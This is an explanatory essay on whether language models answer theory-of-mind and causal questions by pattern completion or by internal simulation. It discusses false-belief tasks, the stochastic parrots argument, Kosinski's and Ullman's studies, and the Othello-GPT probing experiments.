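# Pattern completion or mental simulation: how language models handle unfamiliar social and causal situations

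## What pattern completion and mental simulation mean, and how new cases tell them apart

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from what came before. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. Many of the questions people ask them are about what someone believes, wants or will do, or what would happen if something in a situation changed. The social questions involve what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predict behaviour from them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but simple changes to a test's format can still lower their performance.

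There are two competing explanations of how language models handle social and causal situations. One is pattern completion, in which the models continue regularities learned from similar texts without representing the situation in the story. The other is structured simulation, in which they represent the parts of a situation and how those parts affect one another, then work out what follows. Both explanations predict the right answer for a familiar kind of story, so success there is weak evidence for either. Their predictions differ when a situation combines known parts in a new way.

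### How models learn, and what makes a case new

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide training into two stages. In pretraining, the network works through text and code from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words. It uses the preceding tokens (words or parts of words) to assign a probability to every possible next token. After "To be or not to", most of the probability should fall on "be". An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. The pretrained network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using sample conversations and human rankings of its answers. Reasoning models go through a further round of reinforcement learning, where they learn to write out intermediate steps before answering.

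Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a network must be completing patterns because it predicts tokens. This inference ignores post-training, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does. If keeping track of who saw what helps to predict how a story continues, pretraining may or may not produce a network that keeps track of it, and we can find out only by studying the trained model. The models are also not giant lookup tables, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and their capacity to memorise is limited.

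A more careful sceptic accepts all this but says that the models interpolate. Interpolation means making predictions for cases that resemble the training examples closely enough to fall within the training distribution, the range of cases that the training data covers well. Extrapolation means making predictions for cases where the data gives little or no support. On this view, models interpolate well but extrapolate unreliably.

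Whether a story resembles the training data depends on whether we compare wording or causal structure. A story about Priya, a passport and two drawers may share hardly a word with any story in the training data and still have exactly the same structure as thousands of them. Another story may copy a famous one almost word for word but add a single detail that changes the causal structure and reverses the answer. Whether a case counts as new also depends on when the model was trained. Once researchers publish an altered story, later models may train on it, and outsiders usually cannot check whether they did.

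### The Sally-Anne story and two ways to solve it

The standard example comes from child psychology. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for it? The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move and still believes the marble is there. Psychologists call this kind of test a false-belief task. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced such tasks in 1983, and children begin to pass them around age four.

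Two programs could answer the question. The first-location rule returns the first place the story gives for the object. The belief tracker separately records where the object is and where each character thinks it is. When the object moves, the tracker updates the record of the world, but updates a character's record only if that character perceives the move. After Anne moves the object, the records for the world and for Anne read "box", while Sally's still reads "basket".

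Both programs pass the original test, but they give different answers if Sally leaves the room and watches through a window as Anne moves the marble. The first-location rule still returns the basket, while the belief tracker updates Sally's record and correctly returns the box. Other small changes also lead the two programs to different answers.

| Story and question | First-location rule | Belief tracker (correct) |
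|---|---|---|
| Sally is away when Anne moves the marble. Where will Sally look? | Basket | Basket |
| Sally watches the move through a window. Where will Sally look? | Basket | Box |
| Sally sees Anne move the marble to the box, then leaves, and Anne moves it again to a drawer. Where will Sally look? | Basket | Box |
| Sally is away when Anne moves the marble. Where does Anne think it is? | Basket | Box |

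Windows, marbles and people who leave rooms are all familiar, but the window story combines them in a new way. It tests systematic generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts by using a learned rule for combining them. Philosophers have an older argument about this under the name of systematicity. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman tested language models on altered stories of this general kind, and his results are part of the debate over why small changes cause errors.

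Passing the window story would rule out the first-location rule, but it would not prove that a model tracks beliefs. Researchers have tried to rule out such rules from early on. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out that Michal Kosinski's study of false-belief tasks included control trials against simple heuristics, and they ask for tests of further alternatives such as associative learning. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) built the contrast between belief tracking and simple rules into a whole test set, BigToM. In one of its stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other, and the rest of the story stays the same, so the first-location rule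 must give the wrong answer in one of them.

A slightly better rule passes both, though. It gives the new location if the text says that the character "sees" the change, and the old one otherwise. That rule would fail if Sally learned of the move from a phone call, but it could be extended to handle that case, and then others. With enough extensions, it starts to compute what the belief tracker computes, and the dispute narrows to which cases the extended rule covers. A single altered story is therefore weak evidence, and a varied set in which each story defeats a different simple rule is much stronger.

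A model can also solve problems about people's beliefs with a general mechanism that isn't specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that largely the same internal components of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct handle false beliefs, outdated photographs and copied variables in computer code.

### A causal model that runs in both directions

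The belief tracker covers only one part of how people reason about other minds. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a fuller model of human judgement that is a good template for structured simulation. In this five-part model, the state of the world determines what a person perceives, perception and earlier beliefs determine what they believe now, and belief and desire determine what they do.

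Running the model forward predicts behaviour. Sally doesn't perceive the move, so she still believes the marble is in the basket. She wants the marble, so she goes there. One part of the model can also change while another stays the same. If Sally comes back for her hat instead, she acts differently, though her belief about the marble is the same.

Running the model backward explains behaviour. Baker and colleagues showed people an animated student who leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building to a second parking spot, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. A third truck, which sells Mexican food, sometimes comes to campus but is not there that day. Viewers judged that the student wanted Mexican food most and had believed the Mexican truck was in the second spot. The simple cue "he wants what he walks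 towards" does not yield that answer, because the Mexican truck never appears in the scene.

The inversion uses Bayes' rule. Write $S$ for the situation, $P$ for what the agent perceives, $B_0$ and $B_1$ for the beliefs before and after perceiving it ($B$ for the pair), $D$ for desires and $A$ for the observed action. Then

$$\Pr(B, D, P, S \mid A) \propto \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0, D, S).$$

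The first factor on the right-hand side is the probability of the action given the agent's beliefs and desires. The second is the probability of the new belief given what the agent saw, the third is the probability of seeing it from where the agent stood, and the fourth is the probability of the whole starting point before any action. The first three factors are the forward model. Inverting it means finding the combination of beliefs, desires and percepts that best explains the action.

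Some invented numbers show how this works in Sally's case. Suppose she comes back and walks straight to the box. Before seeing that, an observer gives a 10% chance that she secretly watched the move. If she watched, she would go to the box 95% of the time; if she did not, she would go there 5% of the time, by accident or on a whim. The probability that she watched and went to the box is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the probability that she did not watch but went there anyway is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Seeing her walk to the box therefore raises the observer's estimate that she watched from 10% to 0.095 / 0.14, or about 68%. The first-location rule cannot produce this inference, because it contains no link from actions back to beliefs.

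A language model can count as simulating without containing this equation. On the structured view, something inside the model must play these roles, and changing one part must have the right effects on the others. A model might also simulate only partly, inferring actions from beliefs reliably but beliefs from actions poorly.

The word "simulation" has another meaning in psychology that is easy to confuse with this one. To guess a chess opponent's next move, a player can imagine being the opponent, decide what she would do with the opponent's presumed beliefs and goals, and attribute that decision to the opponent. Simulation theory is the view that people typically understand other minds this way. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal gave the theory its modern form in two 1986 articles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997). Its main rival,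 theory-theory, is the view that people rely on tacit knowledge of how minds work. The causal model of Baker and colleagues fits theory-theory because it works from general assumptions about what people see, infer and plan. Evidence that a language model runs a causal model of Sally would therefore not show that it imagines being Sally.

### Matching the answers or matching the computation

Researchers who disagree about whether language models have theory of mind often mean different things by the term. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) separates the question of whether a model reaches the same judgements as people about the mental state behind an action from the question of whether it reaches them by the same computation. A lookup table of products would match people's answers to multiplication problems, but nobody would say it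 had learned to multiply.

They illustrate the gap with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. Reaching for one's own forehead counts as a sign of recognising oneself. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in view would pass, but it would be silly to conclude that the robot recognises itself or that the test is worthless for children. The test is informative about children because nobody built them to pass it by a trick. That assumption doesn't hold for language models, since false-belief stories are common in their training data.

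Hu and colleagues think evaluations should test the computation behind a model's answers. They observe that most positive claims about language models rest on models giving the same answers as people, while most negative claims come from altered tests meant to examine that computation. Both sets of claims can therefore be true.

Their standard is difficult to apply because researchers disagree about what computation people use. Hu and colleagues list several rival accounts, including imagining oneself in the other's place and reading mental states directly from visible features. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, object to requiring the human method for a different reason. A network might learn a general procedure for addition that differs from the one people use, and it would still be able to add, whereas a table of memorised sums would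 not, because it contains no answer for any other sum. Generality seems the better criterion for distinguishing pattern completion from structured simulation. A model that handled Sally's window, a phone call and a second move by a general method that people don't use would not be completing patterns in the sceptic's sense.

### Why a wrong answer may not show a missing ability

When a language model fails on an altered story, the failure is harder to interpret than it looks. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how well a system does on a given task, from competence, what it can compute under good conditions. The two can differ, as when a student gets a good score by cheating or a competent student freezes in the exam and does badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models question whether good scores reflect competence but accept bad scores as evidence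 that it is missing.

A model can also fail a test because of how the task is set up. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, define a task demand as a difficulty unrelated to the ability under test. For example, researchers can test a model's sensitivity to grammar by asking it to reply "1" or "2" to say which of two sentences is better, or by checking which sentence it gives the higher probability. The first method is more demanding because the model must also interpret the question. Across analogies, trick problems, word prediction and grammar, the openly available models they tested did worse under the more demanding method, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. A small model may therefore fail a false-belief story for reasons other than an inability to reason about beliefs.

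The amount of computation can also change a model's answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn-0125, an experimental 2025 model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars but needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more, though the question and the model's weights stayed the same.

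To solve the story with Sally's window, the solver must also understand that people can see through glass. Gandhi and colleagues found that some of GPT-4's errors in 2023 on altered stories with see-through containers involved this point. GPT-4 made fewer of these errors when a sentence was added saying that the character could see through the object. Any failure can be blamed on a hidden task demand, so that explanation should be believed only if removing the demand reduces the failures.

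Children show a closely similar pattern. Once they pass the false-belief story at about four, many begin to fail the version in which the character watched the move, and they go on failing it until they are eight or ten. They name the old place, as the first-location rule would. William Fabricius, a developmental psychologist, takes this to show that they lack the concept of belief and use a simple rule that a character who can see the scene will act correctly and one who cannot will make a mistake. The character in these stories usually leaves after the move and comes back, so a child using this rule would expect a mistake. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, suspected instead that the question confuses children. Everybody has just watched the marble move, so a child may think "where will she look?" is a trick question.

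They tested 165 children aged four to seven. In the most informative condition, the first character still left and came back, but a second character with a false belief joined the story, which gave the question a clear purpose. The children answered correctly about both characters, which they could not have done using the simple rule. Fabricius replied in 2026 that only the oldest children had really succeeded. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answered that this count included children who could not yet pass a false-belief task, and that among those who could, every age group was right at least 75% of the time. The result favours the view that children have the concept of belief but find the original question confusing. However, Rakoczy and Schidelko concede that the deciding analysis was exploratory, and they leave open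 that children who have the concept sometimes use the simple rule anyway.

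## The case that language models complete patterns

### Stochastic parrots

The best-known statement of the pattern-completion view comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. The paper predates ChatGPT and was written with models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 in mind. Most of it is about the social and environmental harms of ever larger models, but it also contains a short argument about meaning. It argues that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. The training text contains only the forms, so a model learns which forms tend to go together but has no access to what they mean. Bender and colleagues describe such a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, and call it a stochastic parrot. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part in the output.

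Bender, Gebru and colleagues also explain why the output seems meaningful. People work out what a speaker means by modelling what the speaker knows, believes and intends, and they do the same for authors they have never met. This habit leads them to assume that a language model has a mind when it doesn't. According to the paper, the model has no representation of the world or of the reader's state of mind.

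Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the argument to current chatbots. She compares them with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions and convinced some users that it understood them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more complex, but in her view they too are "only manipulating linguistic form". When researchers report that a model reasons, she offers the alternative hypothesis that the model outputs likely words and the people testing it interpret them as reasoning.

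*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys both sides. The sceptics it describes say that fluent models surprise us only because we have no intuition for what statistical correlations can produce at this scale. Human understanding, by contrast, seems to rest on compact causal models, which let people predict, generalise and work out what would have happened otherwise. The paper also reports a 2022 poll of 480 language-processing researchers, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

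### From likely text to failure on new cases

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest recent defences of the view that language models complete patterns. They start from the fact that training rewards likely text. A model asked who first walked on the Moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most likely continuation. The training score does not depend directly on whether the model represents the Moon landing or Sally's belief about her marble.

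The training text is full of descriptions of minds and causes, including explanations that people reasoned out and wrote down. If asked why a car might not start on a cold morning, a model can list a weak battery and thick engine oil, then choose the battery. A mechanic might reason the same way, but on this account the model reproduces the form and content of many mechanics' answers. Likewise, people infer fire from smoke because they know that fire causes smoke, whereas a model has learned that the two words occur together as cause and effect. Some sceptics have developed this into a separate argument that models are "causal parrots".

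If models complete patterns, resemblance is enough for familiar cases. Floridi and colleagues give the example of Alice, who finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor next to a spilt cup of coffee. A model suggests that he slipped, which is a sensible explanation but also a very common story. Unfamiliar cases should reveal the reliance on resemblance. Floridi and colleagues compare the model to a student who has studied many worked examples and can solve a new problem in the same format, but gets stuck when the problem has a twist. In medicine, they expect a model to name a more obvious disease instead of the right one when the symptoms form a new combination.

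The points about training and text establish only that models could reach the right answers through resemblance to familiar cases. The sceptic needs the models' failures on unfamiliar cases to conclude that they do.

### Lookup tables and interpolation

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described the most extreme pattern completer, a machine philosophers now call Blockhead. A conversation of limited length can go only finitely many ways, so in principle programmers could store a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation. The machine would look up the conversation so far and give the stored reply. It could pass for a person, but Block thought it would have no intelligence at all.

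Language models do not work like Blockhead, which looks up its replies in a table. Millière and Buckner acknowledge that the models memorise some passages word for word, but no table built from the training data could cover every new story. If each word of a fifty-word story has ten sensible options, the story can take $10^{50}$ forms, while a training corpus of ten trillion words contains only $10^{13}$ words.

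"Stitching together sequences" suggests something slightly less crude, like the older n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of what followed the previous few words. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post, objects that the description fits those models but not transformers, the network design behind current models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and revises that list, layer by layer, using information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", it can connect "it" with "class". Bender, Gebru and colleagues did note that transformers take in far more context than n-gram models, but they did not think this gave a model access to meaning.

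The serious version of the view is that models interpolate. Each training story can be thought of as a point on a map, with similar stories close together. Training fits a smooth surface of answers over the map, so a new story that lands between known ones gets a sensible answer. A story about Priya and her passport lands among thousands of Sally stories, and the model answers it correctly. The story in which Sally watches through a window also lands among them but needs a different answer. Unless training included enough stories like it, the model gives the usual answer. This version allows for much novelty, and Floridi and colleagues grant that models can recombine known pieces in new ways.

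The interpolation account leaves open what makes two stories similar to a model. If the model has learned to group stories by who saw what, interpolating between them is hard to distinguish from tracking beliefs. The sceptic therefore also has to claim that the learned similarity is mostly superficial, which could turn out to be false of trained models. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations on this scale "spurious" if they gave a model abilities equivalent to human understanding.

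### Why a few failures can outweigh a high score

A model that passes twenty false-belief stories and fails one slightly altered version scores 95%. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, argues against averaging results in this way. He imagines a machine that has supposedly learned to multiply. It correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then completely fails on 213 × 261. A memorised table would explain the successes as well as a general method would, so only the failure helps to tell the two apart.

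A single failure on an altered story can be strong evidence that a model completes patterns. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a general method for tracking beliefs gets 98% of stories right, whether familiar or altered, while a pattern completer gets 98% of familiar stories right but only 30% of altered ones. Twenty passes on familiar stories wouldn't help tell the two apart, because both pass those equally often. A failure on an altered story would be 35 times as likely from the pattern completer (0.70 versus 0.02).

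The result depends heavily on that 2%. If the model with the general method would fail on 20% of altered stories for some other reason, such as not realising that people can see through glass, the same failure favours pattern completion by only 3.5 to 1. Further failures with the same cause would add little. The strongest evidence therefore comes from alterations that make a story no harder. In one of these, Ullman asked where the person who moved the object thinks it is, and GPT-3.5, the model he tested, got it wrong.

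Ullman also wants to start from a strong presumption that models lack theory of mind, because people attribute minds too readily, even to the wind. That is a good reason to distrust the impression a chatbot makes in conversation, but a weaker reason to discount scores on a controlled test, which don't depend on anyone's impression.

A later model may pass the published stories, but this is weak evidence that it tracks beliefs, because it may have trained on them. Ullman chose not to provide a systematic generator of altered stories, since a model could train on its output and improve without anyone finding out what it had learned. He apologised in a footnote because his paper would probably cause this problem for future researchers. The same reasoning applies when a company trains its model on stories that the model is known to fail, because both a pattern completer and a belief tracker should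 pass them afterwards. Similarly, adding 213 × 261 = 55,593 to a memorised multiplication table doesn't help with 214 × 261.

Kinds of alteration that had not been published when the model was trained are a better test, and success on them should count. With the first set of numbers above, each such pass favours the general method by about 3 to 1, and ten independent passes favour it by more than 100,000 to 1. Ullman could still deny that the model has theory of mind, because he holds that a model could pass every variation without it. People judge minds partly by the process behind the behaviour. We can ignore a recording that plays "have a nice day" when a sensor sets it off, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said it. Blockhead supports the same point. But a sceptic who takes this position can no longer rely on test scores and needs evidence about what happens inside the model.

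### The redescription fallacy

Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that a language model's text can't rest on a model of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This comes close to the redescription fallacy, Millière and Buckner's name for concluding from the training objective that a model only predicts tokens. To predict where Sally looks across many stories, a network could learn typical endings or track what she has seen, and training would reward either.

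Floridi and colleagues similarly argue that GPT-5.1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, is still a token-completion model because its hidden reasoning consists of more tokens produced in the same way. This is true, but a system that tracks beliefs could also produce its answers one token at a time.

Some arguments from training are sound. Millière and Buckner note that researchers can use complexity theory to prove limits on what transformers can compute. They also accept that the training data often explains abilities that seem to come from nowhere. If the data includes thousands of chess games, for instance, it's not very mysterious that a model produces plausible moves. Bender's alternative hypothesis also avoids the fallacy if we take it as a demand for evidence, because the claim is then only that high scores are compatible with modelling word forms.

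Training methods have also changed since 2021. The 2021 paper was about systems trained to predict strings of text. *polly wants a better argument*, a blog post, argues that the parrot argument either leaves out today's leading models, which also learn from images and through reinforcement learning, or goes beyond its own premises to cover them. This objection is strongest for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning can reward correct answers instead of likely text. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) concludes that such models are no longer mere stochastic parrots, because they learn to reason by imitating successful reasoners and refining the process, though possibly without fully understanding the concepts involved.

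### What remains of the view, and what it predicts

Two results from late 2026 count against the strongest versions of the pattern-completion view. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), researchers gave several models written descriptions of invented languages whose rules went against common patterns in the training data. The models shifted their answers in the direction the rules required and sometimes translated complex passages exactly, though performance varied between models. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's models, which had no earlier proof to imitate. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Aaronson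 (2026) mocked the "stochastic parrots" label in his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Unlike social reasoning, mathematics has proofs that software can check, and developers can use those checks to train models. No comparable program can check whether a model has understood Sally. A narrower version of the view therefore remains tenable, that models rely on resemblance to familiar cases more than their scores suggest when they answer questions about people and everyday causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, an overview from September 2026, still describes models' outputs as arising mainly from pattern processing.

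To test this version, its defenders have to say in advance which cases are unfamiliar. Floridi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did well on some visual-analogy puzzles because its training data described such puzzles or contained the patterns behind them. They may be right, but unless someone checks the data, that explanation can account for any success. With the unfamiliar cases fixed beforehand, the view makes several predictions:

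- New names and objects should make little difference to a model's accuracy. A change in who saw what should make a large difference, even if the story becomes no longer or harder to read.
- A wrong answer should usually be the right answer to the nearest familiar story. When Sally watches through the window, the model should say "basket".
- Answers about one character should sometimes conflict. A model might predict that Sally will go to the basket, then explain her choice in a way that assumes she knows about the move. Floridi and colleagues say that models can assert a statement in one context and its negation in another.
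- Asked for a cause, a model should favour the common one even when the details point elsewhere. If the coffee spilt only after Bob fell, the model should still tend to suggest that he slipped on it.
- Training on published failures should fix those stories and their close relatives but leave other kinds of alteration about as hard as before.
- Researchers should not find a record of Sally's belief inside the network that they can alter so that the model's answers about what she will do, say and feel all change to match.

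## The case that language models build internal models of situations

The rival view is that a language model answers questions about Sally from an internal record of her situation, which it updates as the story goes on. Defenders of this view argue that training rewards keeping such a record, that recent models pass tests that simple rules fail, and that researchers have found a network that built one without being programmed to. Some also cite theorems about what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned.

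### What prediction rewards

The next word in a story can depend on facts the text never states. If Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, the text may never say where Sally thinks it is, but the word that should follow "Sally walked straight to the" depends on her belief. A network that tracks this belief predicts the word better, so training rewards tracking it.

How strong this pressure is depends on the training text. Giving probability $p$ to the word that actually comes next costs a network $-\log_2 p$ bits. Suppose the character missed the move in 95% of the training stories and saw it in the other 5%. A network that ignores who saw what can do no better than give the old place a probability of 95% every time, which costs it 0.29 bits per story on average. A network that tracks the belief perfectly pays nothing. If the two kinds of story were equally common, ignoring the belief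 would cost a full bit. In general, if $X$ is the next word, $Z$ the hidden fact and $C$ the cues that the network already uses, tracking $Z$ can lower the average cost by

$$I(X;Z\mid C)=H(X\mid C)-H(X\mid C,Z),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the word.

A sceptic can accept the formula and still object on the basis of $C$. If characters who learn of a move nearly always "see" it, a rule based on that word earns almost all the reward, and training puts little pressure on the model to learn anything better. The argument is therefore stronger for varied text, where people find things out in many ways, than for a set of similar stories.

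*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) argues that ordinary language is varied enough for a model to learn to track beliefs. It often describes people whose beliefs differ from each other and from the facts, and even a short sentence such as "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy" makes little sense to a reader without the concept of a belief. Kosinski adds that theory of mind in people seems to grow with language, since people with very little exposure to language acquire it late. This evidence is only suggestive, because children also learn from watching and dealing with others.

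Grammar provides firmer evidence. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on text in which subject and verb were side by side, which still made the verb agree when many words came between the two. In other experiments, erasing information about singular and plural from a model's internal states damaged agreement. Training a model only to predict text can therefore produce an internal record of something the text doesn't state. But grammar is a fact about the text itself, and philosophers disagree about whether the same training can give a network states whose function is to carry information about the world. Some think only later training on human preferences could do that.

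### Kosinski's false-belief study

The best-known behavioural evidence comes from the same paper by Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford. He gave 11 models 40 false-belief tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories for the tasks in August 2021, and Kosinski revised them in 2023 after reviewers objected to some details.

Half the tasks follow the Sally-Anne pattern. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school, and Mark moves it to a box while he is away. The other half involve misleading labels. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model had to continue one sentence about what is really in the bag (correct answer "popcorn") and another in which Sam phones a friend to say what she has found (correct answer "chocolate").

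Each task also had three control stories in which the character's belief is true. John is still in the room when Mark moves the cat, or Mark phones to tell him about the move, or Mark takes the cat out and puts it back in the basket. Kosinski then swapped the two places, or the contents and the label, in all four stories. Each of the resulting eight stories had two test sentences, and a model solved a task only if it got all 16 right. The first-location rule fails because it predicts that John will look in the basket even after the phone call. A rule that looks for the word "sees" also fails, because the first control story never mentions that John saw anything, and the reader has to infer it from his being in the room.

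Smaller and older models solved none of the tasks. A version of GPT-3 from January 2022 solved 5%. Its November 2022 successor, GPT-3-davinci-003, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 each solved 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about the average score of six-year-olds in a meta-analysis of 178 studies.

The comparison with children is rough, and in one respect it understates GPT-4's performance, because the scoring was much stricter than is usual with children. A model that got each sentence right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only 72% of the tasks. The children's average also comes from false-belief stories, and many six-year-olds fail the version in which the character watched the move. However, GPT-4 solved 90% of the label tasks but only 60% of the Sally-Anne tasks, which is a wide gap if it has a general ability to track beliefs. Kosinski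 points out that scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.98 across the 11 models and takes this as a sign of a single underlying ability. But the models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and almost any two language tests would correlate strongly across that range.

Kosinski found more telling evidence when he gave GPT-4 the story about the cat one sentence at a time. After Mark moved the cat, the model's probability that the cat was in the box rose to about 100%, while its probability that John would look in the basket stayed at about 100%, as it should if the model tracks beliefs.

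Later tests went beyond simple false beliefs. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions about nested mental states, such as what one person thinks another believes a third person knows. GPT-4 matched adults overall and did better than them on questions with six levels of nesting. Flan-PaLM, a Google model, came close to adult performance.

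### Kosinski's dilemma and the replies

As Hu and colleagues summarise it, the study's most controversial conclusion is that either theory of mind has emerged in language models without anyone designing it, or the classic tests don't measure theory of mind in people. It looks like special pleading to drop a test we have trusted for forty years as soon as a machine passes it.

A sceptic can cite the mirror-test robot to argue that a test can be informative about children but not about machines. Kosinski's controls make this argument harder to defend, because they rule out the most obvious tricks. GPT-4 might still have used some other rule, but the sceptic should then give some account of what it might be.

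The controls also settled part of an earlier dispute, mostly in the critics' favour. The first version of the paper, from February 2023, relied heavily on GPT-3-davinci-003, which then solved 90% of the tasks. Ullman altered two of the stories and found that the same model failed. Kosinski objected that a few chosen failures cannot show how often a model fails, and suggested that the model might not have understood the word "transparent". But davinci-003's score fell to 60% after he revised the stories and to 20% after he added the controls, so Ullman's examples had been a good indication of how that model performed. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%.

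The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, and the journal published a reply from Pang and colleagues in July 2025. Because the scores rose so suddenly, they suspect that developers trained the newer models on theory-of-mind tasks. A model trained this way should attribute false beliefs to characters who have none, for example when the story makes clear that the container is transparent. They also call for tasks with a radically different pattern, not just new names and objects, and suggest training an older model on such tasks. If its scores rose a lot, patterns in the data could explain the newer models' success.

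The suggestion about older models would probably not settle much. Kosinski already accepts that models have encountered similar stories. He calls this exposure central to his argument, because he thinks people also acquire theory of mind through stories about conflicting beliefs. An older model that improved after training on such stories would therefore fit both accounts. Tasks with a new pattern would be a better test. GPT-4's errors with transparent containers in 2023 are weak evidence of special training, because in some of them the model failed to account for people seeing through the material.

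### A network that learned the Othello board

Even perfect test scores would not show what happens inside a model. The strongest evidence that prediction can produce an internal record comes from a much simpler case, the small transformer Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues presented in 2022 in *Emergent World Representations*.

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained their network to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, such as "d3, c3". The lists give the square of each new disc but never the colours on the board, and the researchers did not give the network the rules.

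The opening shows why the colours matter. White starts with discs on d4 and e5, and Black on d5 and e4. Black plays d3, which traps the white disc on d4 and turns it black. White can now play c3, because a black disc on d4 lies between c3 and the white disc on e5. The list of moves so far contains only "d3", so to predict that c3 is legal, the network must somehow account for the unlisted change on d4.

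Li and colleagues then looked for information about the board in the network's internal activity. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes this activity as input, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty at a given point in the game. The probe did this accurately, so the activity did contain information about the board.

To test whether the network used this information to choose its moves, they altered the activity until the probe read a different colour on one square, let the network continue from there, and checked which moves it predicted. The predictions changed to fit the altered board. In the opening above, turning d4 back to white in this way should make c3 illegal and make d2, d6 and f4 legal, even though the list of moves is still just "d3".

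The two steps match the two conditions that Millière and Buckner set for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information in a way that suits the thing. They add that a real representation can be wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer, a probe should find the wrong value inside the model, and correcting that value should correct the answer.

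Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, are more cautious about such experiments. A researcher decides in advance what the probe should look for and trains it on the right answers, so it can be unclear whether the representation of the board is in the network, in the probe or partly in both. They also warn that the reasoning is circular, because expecting sensible moves after an edit already assumes something close to a causal model of the game.

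The editing result is hard to explain without a usable record of the board, so it refutes the claim that next-token training can only produce links between words. It does not show that large language models keep similar records of the people in a story. Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, whereas a character's beliefs can depend on a phone call, a view through a window or a lie. The nearest counterpart for beliefs is Sahin and colleagues' work on the components of a Qwen model.

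### Heuristics and the inductive-bias probe

Othello-GPT's internal board may come from a large collection of narrow rules. A 2024 analysis concluded that a network trained on Othello computes with such a "bag of heuristics", and a study of arithmetic in language models found much the same. One rule might be that if the first move is d3, the disc on d4 is black. Enough of these rules produce a mostly correct board without any general rule for trapping discs. This is compatible with the editing experiment, because narrow rules can produce a record of the board that other parts of the network use. However, relying on narrow rules makes errors more likely on boards that the rules don't cover.

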